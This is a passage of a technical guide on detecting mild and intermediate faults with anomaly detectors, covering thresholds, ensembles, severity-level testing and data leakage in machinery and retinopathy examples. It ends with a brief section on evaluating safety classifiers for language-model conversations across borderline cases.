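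An inspection team may care more about what share of its alarms are false. In the example, 99 of the 174 alarms (57%) are false at a 1% false-alarm rate. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, can keep this share below a chosen limit on average. For m new cases, the procedure finds the largest k for which the kth-smallest p-value is at most k/m times the limit, then raises alarms for the k cases with the smallest p-values. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) builds on this work with upper bounds on the share of false alarms in a given set of results, rather than on the average share.

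### Combining repeated readings

Most faults persist, so the detector can check for them more than once. Suppose a single reading has a 1% false-alarm rate and detects 75% of mild faults. If the detector raises an alarm only when at least two of three readings exceed the threshold, and their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.03% and the detection rate rises to 84%. If all three readings have the same error, the rates remain 1% and 75%.

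Averaging can reveal faults that are hard to detect in single readings. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches a mild fault that shifts the measurement by one standard deviation only 9% of the time. The average of nine independent readings has a third of the noise, so the same shift is now three standard deviations and the detection rate rises to 75%. The detector also makes one decision every nine minutes instead of every minute, which cuts false alarms from about 14 a day to fewer than two.

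However, readings a minute apart are rarely independent. If every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine of them raises the detection rate only from 9% to 16%, and averaging more can't raise it above 18%. An engineer who calculated the threshold for nine readings as if they were independent would get false alarms 15% of the time instead of 1%.

The simplest solution is to combine the readings and then set the threshold using combined scores from held-out normal periods. The spread of those scores already reflects the correlation between readings. The engineer then needs several hundred normal periods, preferably spread over many days, rather than several hundred readings.

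Combining p-values is riskier, because comparing every reading with the same held-out cases makes their p-values dependent even if the readings are independent. If the held-out scores happen to be low, all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values. When it combines three times as many readings as there are held-out cases, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% in large samples. They also derived a correction.

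### Scores from the training data

In their July 2020 tests, Jin and colleagues set the threshold using the normal cases they had trained the models on. Such a threshold is often too low, because a model fits its training cases better than new ones.

The error can be large in the distance check with 100 features. Suppose an engineer estimates the averages and correlations of the features from 200 healthy machines. The squared distances of those machines average about 100, but those of new healthy machines average about 204. If the engineer sets the threshold so that 1% of the training machines exceed it, about 99% of new healthy machines would trigger an alarm.

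The error shows up as a much higher false-alarm rate on held-out normal cases than on training cases. The error may have contributed to the extra false alarms on normal wines in those tests.

### Saturated scores

When a classifier's probabilities are saturated (very close to 0 or 1), rounding can make many normal cases tie at exactly 0, so the engineer can't place a threshold between them.

In the earlier rounding example, raising an alarm for any score above zero gives a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and catches 39% of mild faults. The next lower threshold raises an alarm for every machine, so no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, at which the alarm would catch 75% of mild faults.

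The remedy, as before, is to use the log-odds, which for two classes is the classifier's raw output before the final sigmoid function turns it into a probability. A classifier with one normal class and several fault classes has one raw output per class, and the equivalent score is

s(x) = ln(Σ exp(z_fault)) − z_normal

where the sum runs over the fault classes. This is the log-odds of any fault against normal. The software should calculate it directly from the raw outputs, because taking the logarithm of a rounded probability can't recover the lost differences.

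Random forests can produce ties for another reason. If the score is the share of 64 trees that vote "faulty", it has only 65 possible values. Moving the threshold by one vote might change the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 1.8%. With ties, the p-value rule still keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit, but it may raise fewer alarms than the engineer intended. Averaging the trees' probabilities instead of their votes usually gives more distinct scores.

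To find ties, the engineer can plot the normal scores and look for a spike at 0, or count the distinct values among the highest 5%.

### Drift and hidden faults in normal data

If healthy readings in the one-measurement example drift upwards by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to 3.4%, or from 14 to 49 false alarms a day. People notice this quickly. An equal downward drift is easier to miss because false alarms fall to about three a day, even though the detection rate for mild faults drops from 75% to 57%.

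The engineer can look for drift by plotting each machine's weekly median and 99th percentile scores. If all the machines' scores shift together, the weather or a software update is a likely cause. If only one machine's scores shift, that machine may have a fault, so someone should inspect it before resetting its threshold.

An overall false-alarm rate can also hide differences between conditions. If one day in six is hot, a rate of 5% on hot days and 0.2% on other days averages 1%. Separate thresholds for hot days and other days would correct this, but setting each one requires enough normal cases from those days.

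Updating the threshold automatically from recent data resembles the radar method, but a slowly growing fault can raise the threshold along with its own score. Radar detectors reduce this problem by ignoring the distances closest to the one being tested. For a machine, the engineer can leave out the most recent weeks, or use only data from just after an inspection that found no fault.

Faults hidden in the "normal" data have a similar effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such faults often push the false-alarm rate well below its target, because faulty cases usually have high scores, which raises the threshold. If 5% of the held-out cases in the example are really mild faults, the threshold rises from 2.33 to about 3.85, and the detection rate for mild faults falls from 75% to 20%. A false-alarm rate far below the target on expert-confirmed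 healthy cases is the warning sign. Removing the faults that an expert finds among the highest-scoring held-out cases can correct the threshold, but removing every high-scoring case without checking it would make the threshold too low.

### When the score does not respond to mild faults

If mild faults don't change the score, no threshold helps, because the detection rate for mild faults equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. This nearly happened in the constructed example when the wrong features were chosen.

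Lowering the threshold catches more faults even if the score is random, so a higher detection rate alone does not show that the score is useful. When the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 10%, the detection rate of a random score also rises by nine percentage points. In the one-measurement example, the same change raises the detection rate by 21 points, from 75% to 96%.

An engineer with some confirmed mild cases can plot their scores over those of normal cases. If the two distributions coincide, the score does not respond to mild faults. With only 20 mild cases, the plot can reveal a large difference but not a small one. Chance is an implausible explanation if ten of the 20 exceed a threshold that only 1% of normal cases exceed, but at least one would exceed it by chance about 18% of the time.

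## Using several models and their disagreement

An engineer can train several detectors on the same normal and severe cases and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the example with one measurement, boundaries at readings of 4 and 6 both separate the training classes almost perfectly. One model labels a machine with a reading of 5 faulty and the other labels it normal, so the engineer can send the machine to a technician instead of trusting either label. This doesn't require any intermediate cases, but it works only if the models put their boundaries in different places.

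### How to make the members differ

Bagging gives each member of an ensemble a different random sample of the training cases. The usual version draws as many cases as the training set contains, with replacement, so each member misses about 37% of them. Feature bagging gives each member a random subset of the measurements instead.

Neural networks trained on identical data can also differ, because training starts from random weights and can end at different solutions. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the random seed also affects how the software batches examples and alters training images. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that an ensemble that adds bagging may do worse than a single network trained on all the data.

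Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute than training several networks, but its predictions tend to be more alike than theirs. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained from different starting weights with variants of a single trained network, including dropout variants. The separately trained networks offered a better combination of accuracy and diversity. The paper also measured how much the predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10 diverged on photographs of house numbers. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions, the divergence was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.155 for random variants of one network and 0.153 for snapshots from a single training run.

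*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) also found that separate networks did best. On heavily corrupted photographs, dropout and the ensemble of separate networks were both about 58% accurate, but dropout had a calibration error of 25 percentage points and the ensemble had one of 21. The members of a BatchEnsemble, which share most of their weights to save memory, hardly disagreed.

Dropout is particularly weak in the gap between two groups of training data, where intermediate cases often lie. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) trained models on two clusters of points and examined predictions along the line joining the clusters. Dropout was often more confident between the clusters than at them. A more exact method, which treats the network as infinitely wide, was correctly less certain in the gap. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural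 Networks* (2019) found similar overconfidence in another approximate method by withholding the middle region of standard datasets. This resembles withholding the middle severity levels, although the models predicted numbers rather than classes.

### Sending doubtful "normal" labels to a person

In *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (August 2020), Jin and colleagues tested whether ensembles could find intermediate cases that a detector had labelled normal. They used data from the RP-1043 chiller and 88,702 retina photographs, and counted SL3 and SL4 as severe in both datasets.

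For the chiller, the researchers built ensembles of decision trees and of small neural networks by bagging the training readings. They compared ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 25 members with single models. For the retina images, they trained a pool of networks with two designs and varying image resolution, training time and image alterations, then drew ensemble members from it at random. The main text gives the same four ensemble sizes for both datasets, but the appendix mentions only 5 and 10 for the retina images.

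Mild retinopathy belonged to the negative class, as in Jin's dissertation, so moderate retinopathy was the only intermediate stage that the networks could miss. The results therefore don't show whether an ensemble would find the earliest signs of disease.

Jin and colleagues varied the share of the available intermediate cases in the development set from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points. They used this set for training and for choosing thresholds. At 0%, the models learned only from normal and severe cases.

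Ordinary screening sends only the alarms to a person. Jin and colleagues added a review of cases labelled normal:

1. The ensemble raises an alarm if its average score exceeds the threshold.
2. An uncertainty measure ranks all the cases labelled normal.
3. A person checks a fixed share of them, starting with the most doubtful.

They counted the faults that remained undetected, assuming the reviewer always finds the correct label. They also calculated the share of reviewed "normal" cases that were faults, which they called false negative precision.

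### What the review experiments found

Lower thresholds again caught more intermediate cases. The models with the strictest false-alarm limits missed many cases, so they were not sensitive enough, although one figure caption calls them "too sensitive".

Adding a fifth of the available intermediate cases to the development set greatly improved detection. This was the smallest nonzero share tested, but it could be thousands of closely related chiller readings from the same runs as the test readings. The result is therefore good evidence for collecting intermediate cases, though it doesn't show that a handful is enough.

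Even an ensemble of five models missed substantially fewer faults than a single model. Tree ensembles kept improving as they grew. Ensembles of neural networks gained less, probably because a single network is a stronger classifier than a single tree. In their July 2020 tests, Jin and colleagues had found that larger ensembles could also catch fewer of the mildest faults than smaller ones.

The researchers also compared ranking doubtful cases by how close the average score is to the alarm threshold with ranking them by how much the members' scores vary. Closeness to the threshold left fewer faults undetected, and more of the cases it selected were real faults. Reviewing the cases selected by either measure found few additional faults, so the variance mostly identified faults that the average had already found.

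### Why variance can miss a doubtful case

For K members with scores y₁ to y_K, an average score ȳ and an alarm threshold τ, the two measures are

- closeness = 1 − |ȳ − τ|
- variance = Σ(yₖ − ȳ)² / (K − 1)

Suppose an ensemble has five members and the threshold is 0.5. The table also includes mutual information, another common measure of disagreement. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Entropy is 0 for a fully certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split.

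| Members' scores | Average | Closeness | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Four at 0, one at 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.162 | 0.59 bits |
| All at 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The detector labels all three cases normal because none of the averages exceeds 0.5. The third case is the most doubtful, since every member gives a fault a probability of 0.5. Variance and mutual information rank it no higher than the first case because the members agree perfectly, while closeness to 0.5 ranks it highest.

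Something similar can happen with images. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) found that mutual information calculated with dropout was low near the boundaries between clusters of handwritten digits, where there are images halfway between two digits.

For cases labelled normal, the average ȳ is never above the threshold τ, so closeness equals 1 − τ + ȳ. Ranking these cases by closeness therefore gives the same order as ranking them by anomaly score, so reviewing the most doubtful ones is equivalent to setting a second, lower alarm threshold.

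Suppose 100 of 10,000 machines have mild faults and the readings follow the earlier distributions, N(0,1) for healthy machines and N(3,1) for mild faults. A classifier with its boundary at 5 catches two of the faults. If a technician checks the 100 highest-scoring machines labelled normal, about 61 of them will be faulty. Lowering the alarm threshold from 5 to about 2.66 would send the same machines to the technician. A single model can pick out these machines as well as an ensemble can, provided the software doesn't round the scores.

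The review scheme finds more faults than ordinary screening partly because a person checks more cases. A fairer comparison would lower the threshold for ordinary screening until both methods required the same number of checks.

### The theorem behind the preference for the average

Jin and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of the average. They assume that the members' scores for case i follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters αᵢ and βᵢ. They also assume that αᵢ + βᵢ equals the same constant c for every case. The average score and the variance are then

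- μᵢ = αᵢ/c
- σᵢ² = μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)/(1 + c)

Now take a more severe case j, with μᵢ < μⱼ ≤ 0.5. Both measures should rank j above i, and the expected gaps between the two cases are

- gap in the average = μⱼ − μᵢ
- gap in the variance = [μⱼ(1 − μⱼ) − μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)]/(1 + c)

The gap in the average is always larger. Jin and colleagues then use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, to bound the chance of ranking the two cases in the wrong order. The bound is proportional to 1/(K × gap²), so they conclude that the average, with its larger gap, is more reliable.

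But the gaps are on different scales, so comparing their sizes doesn't settle the question. With c = 10, μᵢ = 0.1 and μⱼ = 0.3, the gap is 0.2 in the average and 0.011 in the variance. Multiplying every variance by 100 would raise its gap to 1.1 without changing the order of any cases. The simplified bound omits the noise in each measure, and the variance's noise would grow by the same factor. A smaller upper bound on the chance of an error also doesn't prove that errors are less common.

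A fairer comparison is to divide each gap by its standard deviation. With five members, the result is about 2.7 for the average but only about 0.7 for the variance. The average is therefore much more reliable in this example, as the paper concludes.

The larger problem is the assumption that α + β is constant, which means that the average score completely determines how much the members vary. Disagreement then can't add any information to the average. Real ensembles may not behave this way. For example, if all five members give a healthy machine 0.2, while four give a faulty one 0 and the fifth gives it 0.9, the healthy machine's average is 0.2 and the faulty one's is 0.18. Ranking by average would wrongly put the healthy machine first, but ranking by variance would put the faulty one first.

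The assumption makes the variance largest when the average is 0.5, so it rules out cases where all members give 0.5. The theorem therefore can't explain the most obvious weakness of variance. Jin and colleagues fitted beta curves to the scores of selected cases, but a good fit to each case separately would not show that α + β is the same for all of them. Their experiments are better evidence for using the average than the theorem is.

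### When all the members make the same mistake

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error that they all make. In the one-measurement example, a classifier that estimates the average of each class puts its boundary halfway between the two averages. With 1,000 cases per class, random sampling moves this boundary by only about 0.02. Every model assigns a severe-class probability of a few in a billion to a reading of 3, so they all label it normal.

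The models would normally give different labels only for readings between about 4.95 and 5.05, a range that includes about 0.5% of the mild faults, whose readings are centred on 3. A maximum-margin boundary depends on a few extreme training cases, so it varies more, by about 0.25, but a reading of 3 is eight times that distance from the boundary.

Collecting more normal and severe cases makes the members even more alike. In the example, the boundary varies by 0.22 with ten cases per class, 0.02 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 100,000. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model fits the training data, and that this uncertainty disappears with unlimited data even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. The paper tests this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks,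 using a mathematical approximation to represent uncertainty in its last layer. As the training set grew, the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images and approached the performance of a single model. The experiment did not include ensembles, but the argument applies to them too.

In the example with two measurements, the members share the wrong features as well as the boundary. They all learn a rule close to 3x₁ + 10x₂ and give a mild fault at (3, 0) a severe-class probability of about 2 in 10²⁰. Ranking cases by their average score doesn't help much either, because the order is almost exactly the same as a single member's.

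An engineer with some labelled intermediate cases can measure shared errors directly. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) calculates how often each pair of ensemble members gives a test case the same wrong label. Suppose each member misses 40% of mild faults. If their errors are independent, two members will both miss a mild fault 16% of the time. If all the members miss the same faults, two members will both miss one 40% of the time, and a vote among them will catch no more faults than a single model.

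### Recent evidence on near inputs and confident errors

Ensembles still do well in many comparisons. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that ensembles were the best method for detecting out-of-distribution images in segmentation, where a network labels each part of an image. But such results usually concern images from a different dataset or of different quality, not milder cases of a known disease.

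On the RETINA benchmark, which changes the severity, an ensemble of plain networks ranked images better than a single network but missed about as many severe cases at its threshold.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement can disappear as models grow. He trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, combined them into groups and measured the disagreement between groups. Larger groups agreed more closely, even on photographs of house numbers, and gradually got worse at detecting those photographs. This is expected mathematically because the averages of larger groups all approach the same value.

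Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside wide networks, which may act like ensembles whose outputs have already been averaged. In his tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less but became slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing, so less disagreement doesn't always mean a worse ranking. An engineer who uses a fixed cutoff for "high disagreement" should choose it again after changing the network's size.

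Newer papers on other applications also advise caution. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace slow engineering simulations, warns that an ensemble of closely correlated models can show little uncertainty even when their shared prediction is wrong. It also notes that measuring disagreement does not directly compare a new input with the training inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) recommends treating disagreement as an indicator of the model's uncertainty rather than a complete anomaly score.

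A different check may catch some confident errors that an ensemble misses. Shin and Kim's method compares an image with correctly classified training images from its predicted class. It removes the main directions of variation from the network's features, measures the distance using what remains, and combines that distance with the classifier's confidence. In 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, the combined score ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone.

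The method can't detect an image that is typical of the wrong class, and a very mild case may be such an image if its features look like those of a normal case. Shin and Kim compared their method with 19 others, but none was an ensemble, so their results don't show whether it catches more of the confident errors than an ensemble would.

### Forcing members to differ in the gap

Since ordinary training may produce nearly identical members, an engineer can make them rely on different information. In the two-measurement example, feature bagging helps by training one member on the first measurement alone and another on the second. For a mild fault at (3, 0), the first member gives a fault probability of 0.99 and the second gives almost 0. Their average is 0.49, compared with less than 0.01 for an average healthy machine.

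Both the average and the disagreement now indicate the fault. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the average detects 75% of mild faults, compared with 7% for the rule that uses both measurements. It also detects nearly all severe faults, because the second member detects them.

The subsets have to be small enough to separate the useful measurements from the dominant ones. In the July 2020 chiller tests, each member used 14 of the 16 measurements, so only about one member in eight would lack a given measurement. If three measurements showed the same obvious symptom of a severe fault, every member would have at least one of them. The August tests only bagged the training readings, so all the members could use the same symptom. If the subsets are very small, however, many members may have no useful measurement.

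Other methods train ensemble members to agree on the training data but disagree on additional inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) creates those inputs by blurring the training images. The researchers chose blur after testing how different corruptions affected five separately trained networks. They then trained several small output layers to make different predictions on the blurred images.

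For a severity scale, the additional inputs should resemble real intermediate cases. They could be blends of normal and severe cases, but models that disagree on blends may not disagree on real mild faults with different symptoms. Forcing the models to disagree can also make healthy cases look doubtful, so the engineer should count how many held-out normal cases would go to a reviewer.

An engineer can also choose models by testing them on faults left out of their training. In *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) leave out one group of faults in each round of training and use it to check the model. Averaging the models from all the rounds gives an ensemble whose members have learned from different sets of faults. The researchers report substantial improvements in detecting unseen faults in a power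 network, a chiller and an air-handling unit.

Even without intermediate cases, the engineer could train models on five of the six types of severe chiller fault and test them on the sixth, leaving out each type in turn. This would reject models that recognise only particular faults, but a model could pass by relying on a symptom that all severe faults share. If the engineer has data from SL3 as well as SL4, leaving out SL3 is a more relevant test because it favours models that still work when symptoms are weaker.

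## Testing a detector across the severity range

An overall detection rate depends on how many mild, moderate and severe cases the test happens to include. Suppose that a detector catches 20% of mild faults, 70% of moderate ones and 99% of severe ones, and that faults in the field are 70% mild, 20% moderate and 10% severe. Out of 1,000 faults:

| Severity | Faults | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
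| Mild | 700 | 140 | 560 |
| Moderate | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Severe | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 379 | 621 |

The overall detection rate is about 38%, but a test on severe faults alone would give 99%, and a test with equal numbers at each level would give 63%. Each figure is correct for its own mix of cases. A buyer who knows the rate for each of the three levels can calculate the overall rate for any mix by multiplying each rate by that level's share of the faults and adding the results. For a plant whose faults are 30% mild, 30% moderate and 40% severe, the overall rate is 67%.

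The AUC has the same problem, because the AUC for a mixture of severities is the average of the AUCs for the separate levels, weighted by each level's share of the mixture.

### The test protocol

1. **Withhold whole severity levels.** Keep every case from SL1 to SL3 out of training, and don't use these cases to choose features, settings, thresholds or the moment to stop training.
2. **Fix the false-alarm rate.** Set the threshold on held-out normal cases, then count the false alarms on new normal cases and report that figure too.
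3. **Report the detection rate at each level**, with the number of cases and a confidence interval.
4. **Plot the anomaly score against severity.**
5. **Count confident misses separately.**

After the test, the engineer can retrain the detector on all the severity levels. The test results then describe the earlier version, and probably understate how well the new one detects the levels missing from the original training data.

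Fixing the false-alarm rate matters because a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the rate an engineer can tolerate. For this reason, Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions*, recommend reporting detection at a stated false-alarm rate. Averaging over fault types can also hide poor detection of particular faults. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, the best network had an average AUC of 93% over four types of bearing fault. At a detection rate of 90%, its false-alarm rate was about 7% for faults on the inner ring but 46% for faults in the cage, which keeps the balls apart.

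If a detector catches 40 of 50 mild faults, its measured detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, the detector would have a 2.5% chance of catching 40 or more of the 50, and if it were at the upper limit, a 2.5% chance of catching 40 or fewer. The same measured rate gives an interval of 44% to 97% with 10 faults and 74% to 85% with 200.

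These intervals assume independent cases. One test set in the bearing study contained up to 240 one-second segments, but they came from only 24 recordings of eight bearings. If a detector labelled 192 of 240 independent segments correctly, the interval would run from 74% to 85%. If all ten segments from each recording received the same label, there would effectively be only 24 results, and 19 correct out of 24 gives an interval from 58% to 93%. An engineer can account for dependence between segments by drawing whole machines at random with replacement, recalculating the detection rate, repeating the process a few thousand times and reporting the middle 95% of the results. This interval is still rough with only eight machines.

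The engineer plots the score, preferably as log-odds, against severity, with one dot per case and a line at the alarm threshold. The plot shows whether the detector misses mild faults because of the threshold or because of the score itself. It can also reveal a dip, where a worse fault gets a lower score. Cao and colleagues found that some detectors did worse on one low severity level than on the level below it.

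The results also depend on which cases the test counts as normal. When Cao and colleagues repeated their tests with the mildest anomalies counted as normal, most detectors did worse on most datasets. On retinopathy, however, their results improved, because they had already been scoring eyes with mild disease like healthy ones. Counting mild cases as normal can therefore improve the results of a detector that fails to detect them.

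A confident miss is a fault that scores like an ordinary normal case, so a reviewer who checks only doubtful cases would never see it. As with thresholds, comparing a fault's score with the scores of normal cases is a better way to identify these misses than using its predicted probability. In the next table, the alarm threshold allows 1% false alarms, and a reviewer also checks any case below the threshold that scores higher than 90% of normal cases. The columns refer to the two constructed examples from earlier.

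| Mild faults | One measurement (misplaced threshold) | Two measurements (wrong features) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | 75% | 7% |
| Go to the reviewer | 21% | 27% |
| Confident misses | 4% | 66% |

### Keeping near-copies out of the test set

Withholding a severity level isn't a sufficient test if the test cases come from the same machines as the training cases. A vibration recording reflects the particular bearing and how it was mounted, so a classifier can learn to recognise the bearing instead of the fault. This is a form of data leakage, a link between inputs and labels that exists only because of how researchers collected or divided the data.

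The bearing study measured the effect on three public datasets. The researchers kept each trained model fixed and changed only the test set, so a smaller number of training bearings couldn't explain a lower score on unfamiliar bearings. The table gives the average AUC for a network that used the raw vibration signal.

| Dataset | Unfamiliar bearings | Training bearings, at a new load, speed or severity | Later parts of the training recordings |
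|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 87% | 90% | almost 100% |
| Paderborn University | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Case Western Reserve University | 63% | 100% | 100% |

The Ottawa result is the most relevant to severity tests. Each Ottawa bearing was recorded when healthy, with a weak fault and with a strong fault. The researchers moved the training bearings' strong-fault recordings from the training set to the test set. This raised the AUC by 3 points over a test on unfamiliar bearings, and by 4 and 6 points for networks that used processed versions of the signal. The gain was probably smaller than in the other two datasets because each Ottawa bearing appears both healthy and faulty, so recognising the bearing doesn't reveal whether it is damaged. In the other datasets, each damaged bearing has only one type of fault, so recognising the bearing is enough to identify the fault.

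Leakage can also make the worse model look better. In one simulation, bearings had three features that indicated a fault and one feature that was unique to each bearing. The highest possible accuracy on new bearings was 90.3%. Logistic regression exceeded this limit and beat a small decision tree when tested on bearings from the training set, but the tree did better on new bearings once the training set included at least four bearings.

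Many published results come from detectors tested on the same bearings they were trained on. The researchers examined 18 papers from 2025, ten of them drawn at random from one journal's papers on the topic. Eight papers divided their data at random, nine divided it by operating condition, such as load, and one didn't explain its method. None of the 17 papers that explained their method kept the training and test bearings apart, and all 17 reported scores above 97%.

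An engineer should therefore split the data by whatever will be new when the detector is in use. If it will monitor new machines, all the data from each machine should go in either the training set or the test set. If a factory's records don't identify individual bearings, the bearing study suggests splitting by sensor, or by groups of neighbouring sensors, because one sensor can pick up vibrations from the next bearing. In medicine, all of a patient's images should go in the same set, including those of both eyes and from repeat visits.

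With 20 machines, an engineer could combine this split with withheld severity levels as follows:

| Severity | Machines 1–10 | Machines 11–14 | Machines 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
| SL1 to SL3 | Extra check | Not used | Test |
| SL4 | Training | Not used | Test |

The extra check shows how much the detector depends on familiar machines. If the detector catches far more mild faults on machines 1 to 10 than on machines 15 to 20, it has probably learned something about the machines themselves.

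The RP-1043 experiments can't provide this comparison because all the readings come from one chiller. They show how classifiers handle new severities on the chiller they were trained on, and detection rates on another chiller could be lower.

A detector's performance also depends on how many different machines are in its training set. When the amount of training stayed the same but the samples came from more bearings, the AUC on unfamiliar bearings rose in every dataset.

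### Stratification-aware cross-validation

Engineers often choose a model by cross-validation, in which they split the development data into several parts and check each model on the part left out of its training. If they split the data at random, every type of fault appears in both the training data and the part left out, so the procedure favours models that recognise familiar faults.

The stratification-aware version by Tan and colleagues, introduced earlier as a way to build an ensemble, instead leaves out one group of faults in each round. The engineer checks each candidate model on the omitted group and on held-back cases from the other groups, then keeps the settings that work best across all rounds. The final detector can be the average of the models from all rounds or a new model trained on all the data with those settings.

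Tan and colleagues reserved a further group solely for the final test. Their method missed fewer of these unfamiliar faults than random cross-validation or a single random split, and averaging the models worked better than training a new one. However, they showed results only for the difficult cases. For most of the groups they held out, all the methods missed almost no faults, perhaps because those faults resembled ones in the training set. On the chiller, the difficult faults were the refrigerant leak and condenser fouling, whose readings are also among the closest to normal. They also mention keeping the settings with the highest "test scores". If those scores came from the final test, the results would be optimistic.

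The groups were fault types, fault locations and electrical impedances, not severity levels, and a detector that detects new types of fault may still miss milder ones. The same researchers' results suggest that these are different problems. Disagreement between models was a better guide than the average score to missed faults of an unfamiliar type, but the average had been better for mild versions of familiar faults.

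If the groups are SL3 and SL4, the round that leaves out SL3 is the more relevant test, so the engineer should choose the model by its result in that round instead of its average over both. The detection rate at SL3 is then no longer a fair estimate, because it influenced the choice, so the final test needs cases from SL1 or SL2.

### Testing without labelled intermediate cases

An engineer who has no labelled intermediate cases can still run four weaker tests.

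One test is to withhold the mildest severe cases from training and check whether the detector catches them. This requires a severity ranking that doesn't come from the detector, such as the weight of lost refrigerant or an expert's grade. If the detector misses many of the withheld cases, it will almost certainly miss milder ones with the same symptoms. Catching them is much weaker evidence that it will also catch milder cases. In the example with one measurement, the mildest tenth of severe faults have an average reading of about 8.2. A detector with its boundary near 5 catches practically all of them but misses 98% of mild faults. The test also provides no information about early symptoms that disappear or change later.

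If a machine has run-to-failure records, the engineer can apply the detector to earlier and earlier readings and note when the alarms begin. This shows how much warning the detector would have given of a fault that developed naturally. It doesn't give a detection rate for mild faults, because nobody knows when the fault began. A reading that triggers no alarm a month before the failure may come from a machine that was still healthy.

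Chance alarms can also look like early warnings. If each hourly reading has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a healthy machine has a 63% chance of at least one alarm in 100 hours. The engineer should apply the same rule to machines of similar age that didn't fail, which also helps to separate the fault from ordinary ageing. The bearing study points out that testing on later readings from a bearing whose healthy readings were in the training set is not the kind of leakage described above. Recognising the bearing would push the classifier towards "healthy", the wrong answer.

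Engineers can test a detector by **inducing small faults**. They know exactly when each fault began and how large it is, so they can measure the detection rate at each severity level. This test can't show that natural faults look the same as induced ones. In the Paderborn data, earlier researchers found that models trained on artificial damage did poorly on naturally worn bearings. Doctors can't induce disease, and adding artificial lesions to healthy images tests only whether the detector finds artificial lesions.

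**Experts can review a random sample of the cases labelled normal.** Of the four methods, only this one estimates how many faults the detector misses in actual use. Suppose the detector has raised alarms on 100 real faults and labelled 10,000 other cases normal. Experts check 300 of those 10,000 at random and find six faults, or 2%. That suggests the detector missed about 200 faults and caught 33% of the total. The 95% interval for the 2% runs from 0.7% to 4.3%, so the detection rate could be from 19% to 57%. Even if the experts found no faults, there could still be about 100 among the 10,000 cases, and the detection rate could be as low as 50%.

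The sample has to include cases with low scores. Reviewing only the cases the detector is least sure about, as in the experiments with ensembles, finds more faults per check but can't show how many faults the detector still confidently labels normal. The review also can't count faults that the experts miss, so the experts may need a better test than the detector's, such as weighing the refrigerant.

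### Safety classifiers for language models

Developers use classifiers to flag harmful or risky conversations with language models, and these conversations also range from clear cases to borderline ones. No known test from 2025 or 2026 trained such a classifier only on clear cases and then measured how it handled the borderline ones.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had most of the data needed to test a detector across the severity range. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed examples rated 4 to 7 from both the training and test data to avoid ambiguous labels. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes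 conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Because the test excluded the middle of the scale, these results don't show how either classifier labels intermediate cases.

Later studies leave the same gap. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) uses four of the same test collections but varies the amount and kind of training data, not the severity. *BingoGuard* (2025) grades harmful responses by severity, but its training data seems to cover every level.

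Researchers could fill the gap by returning the examples rated 4 to 7 to the test set only and reporting results for each rating. They would first have to decide on the correct labels. A small leak clearly counts as a leak, but people may reasonably disagree about a borderline message. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two versions of a safety classifier called Aegis-Guard, one that treats content that "needs caution" as unsafe and one that treats it as safe. Without an agreed policy, researchers could still check whether the classifier's scores rise with the ratings.

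### Checklist for judging someone else's detector

1. **Where does "normal" end?** Ask which severity levels counted as normal in training and in the test, and who assigned them.
2. **Which levels were in the training data?** A good result on mild cases means something different if the detector learned from similar ones.
3. **How mild were the mildest test cases?** Compare them with the earliest fault or disease stage that you need to catch.
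4. **Did any machine or patient appear in both training and testing?** A random split of recordings or images usually means yes.
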